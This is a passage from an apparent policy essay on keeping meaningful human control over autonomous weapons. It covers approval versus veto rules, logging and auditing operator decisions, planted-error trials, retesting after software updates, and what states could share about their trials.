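A commander could object to an approval rule because it blocks valid attacks as well as mistaken ones. Suppose operators fail to answer 50 of every 1,000 alerts in time, and on average 49 of these concern real launchers and 1 is wrong. The weapons would attack all 50 under a veto but none under an approval rule, so the army would forgo 49 valid attacks to avoid 1 wrong one. But many of the 49 would only be delayed, because the weapon is still in the air and can send another alert. The opportunity is lost only if the launcher escapes or the weapon runs out of fuel. Trials could measure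 how often this happens, and the case for an exception would be much weaker if most launchers were still there a minute later.

There is also a precedent for choosing more control. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, an earlier version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, within an area a person had set. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had its missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

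Differentiated control is weak because its levels describe only a person's formal role. An operator who must approve each target, but has 20 seconds and an overhead image, may exercise less judgement than one who can only veto targets but has a minute and good video. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that design and training determine the quality of involvement, but their levels do not measure that quality. States could combine the two approaches well by using the strict levels as the default and requiring trial results from anyone who proposes an exception. The main difficulty is political, because every exception would need the agreement of states that have failed to agree on much simpler matters.

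### Monitoring and updates

Once the weapon is in service, the unit logs how long the operator looked at each alert, what else was waiting, whether she stopped the attack and what happened after each refusal. Bode also recommends ways for operators to challenge a system's outputs and pass their concerns to the people responsible for earlier stages. An operator may notice that the weapon keeps mistaking beet harvesters for launchers weeks before the error appears in any statistics.

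Auditors need to know how many stops a normal log would contain. If 2 per cent of alerts are wrong, and operators stop 85 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the correct ones, 1,000 alerts should produce about 46 stops. A fall to 20 would be far too large to be chance. It could mean that the software has improved or that the operators have stopped checking, and auditors would have to examine a sample of the attacks that went ahead to tell which.

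Airports test their security screeners on the job. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. An army can plant errors in a similar way during training flights with unarmed weapons. It should not do this during live missions, because a false alert could distract the operator from a real one, and she might dismiss a real family as another test.

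The army repeats the last step whenever something relevant changes, such as the target profile, the display or the operator's orders. A quick retest is not enough, because if operators catch 17 of 20 errors after an update, the rate is still 85 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62 to 97. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate has not fallen by more than 10 percentage points, the army would need about 300 trials with each version of the software. A weapon that learns during use would in principle need such a test for each new version, so in practice the army would have to freeze the software between tests, or impose limits tight enough that the operator's performance matters less.

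### Obstacles and replies

Trials without danger, noise or exhaustion are an imperfect guide to war, and operators who know they are being tested may behave better than usual. These limits affect the measured rates more than the comparisons between settings, and they make bad results more informative than good ones. If rested operators in a quiet room miss 40 per cent of the errors, there is little reason to expect frightened operators to do better, but a good score in the same room does not show that operators will cope in combat. Testing at the end of a long field exercise, when operators are tired, would help.

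The people who run a trial may also want the weapon to pass. Nadibaidze and Bode recommend independent audits and warn against trusting vendors' claims too much. Independent audits are not enough if the programme can repeat a failed test. A system with a 50 per cent chance of passing each test has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The test team should therefore fix the pass mark and the number of trials beforehand and report every attempt, and the programme manager should not know which errors the team will plant.

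Staff can easily treat a process with eight steps and a table as a checklist and stop thinking. Nadibaidze and Bode report a concern that staff will go through legal and ethical frameworks merely to get a system delivered. One safeguard is to require a measurement or worked scenario for each entry, because these are harder to produce without thought than a tick. Another is to give someone outside the programme the power to reject the weapon. That person should also ask at every review which variables are missing from the list.

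Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking most of this. A ministry can give security clearance to auditors who report to parliament, and it can publish its methods but not its results. This is weaker than open scrutiny because the public would still have to trust the auditors, but the public would at least learn whether anybody had run a trial and how large it was.

States also have very different resources, and Nadibaidze and Bode's toolkit does not cover capacity building. The first three steps mostly take the time of people any armed force employs. The main trial would take about 210 hours of operators' time, plus a simulator and people who can analyse the results. A small state could require the seller to supply the simulator and scenarios, or share a test team with its neighbours. It should not simply adopt the seller's results, because its own operators have different training, orders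 and terrain. A state that cannot run a trial can still set tighter limits on where and for how long the weapon is used, or not buy it.

### What states could share

States could exchange trial plans, definitions of a near miss, log formats and general types of planted error without revealing what their weapons can do, and an enemy could make little use of them. Target profiles, sensor performance, the length of the veto window and the actual share of errors caught are much more sensitive.

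Relative results are a useful compromise. The army in the example could report that cutting the veto window to a third of its length lowered, by more than a fifth, the share of errors that operators caught, without giving the actual lengths or shares. This still carries some risk because an enemy could learn from it that sending out many decoys at once might overwhelm the operators, though most enemies will already have guessed this.

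States could also build a common simulator around an invented weapon and have their own operators use it. The results would show how people respond to deadlines, workload and displays, but would reveal almost nothing about any real system. States could agree on the design within the CCW. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have states notify one another of each proposed exception and give their ethical and legal reasons. Each notification could include a summary of the trial's design, with relative results.

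Allies who operate within range of each other's weapons need to know more than this. A pilot's air force should know what criteria an allied battery uses to classify an aircraft as a missile and how long the battery's crew has to decide. Allies can exchange these details under their existing secrecy agreements.
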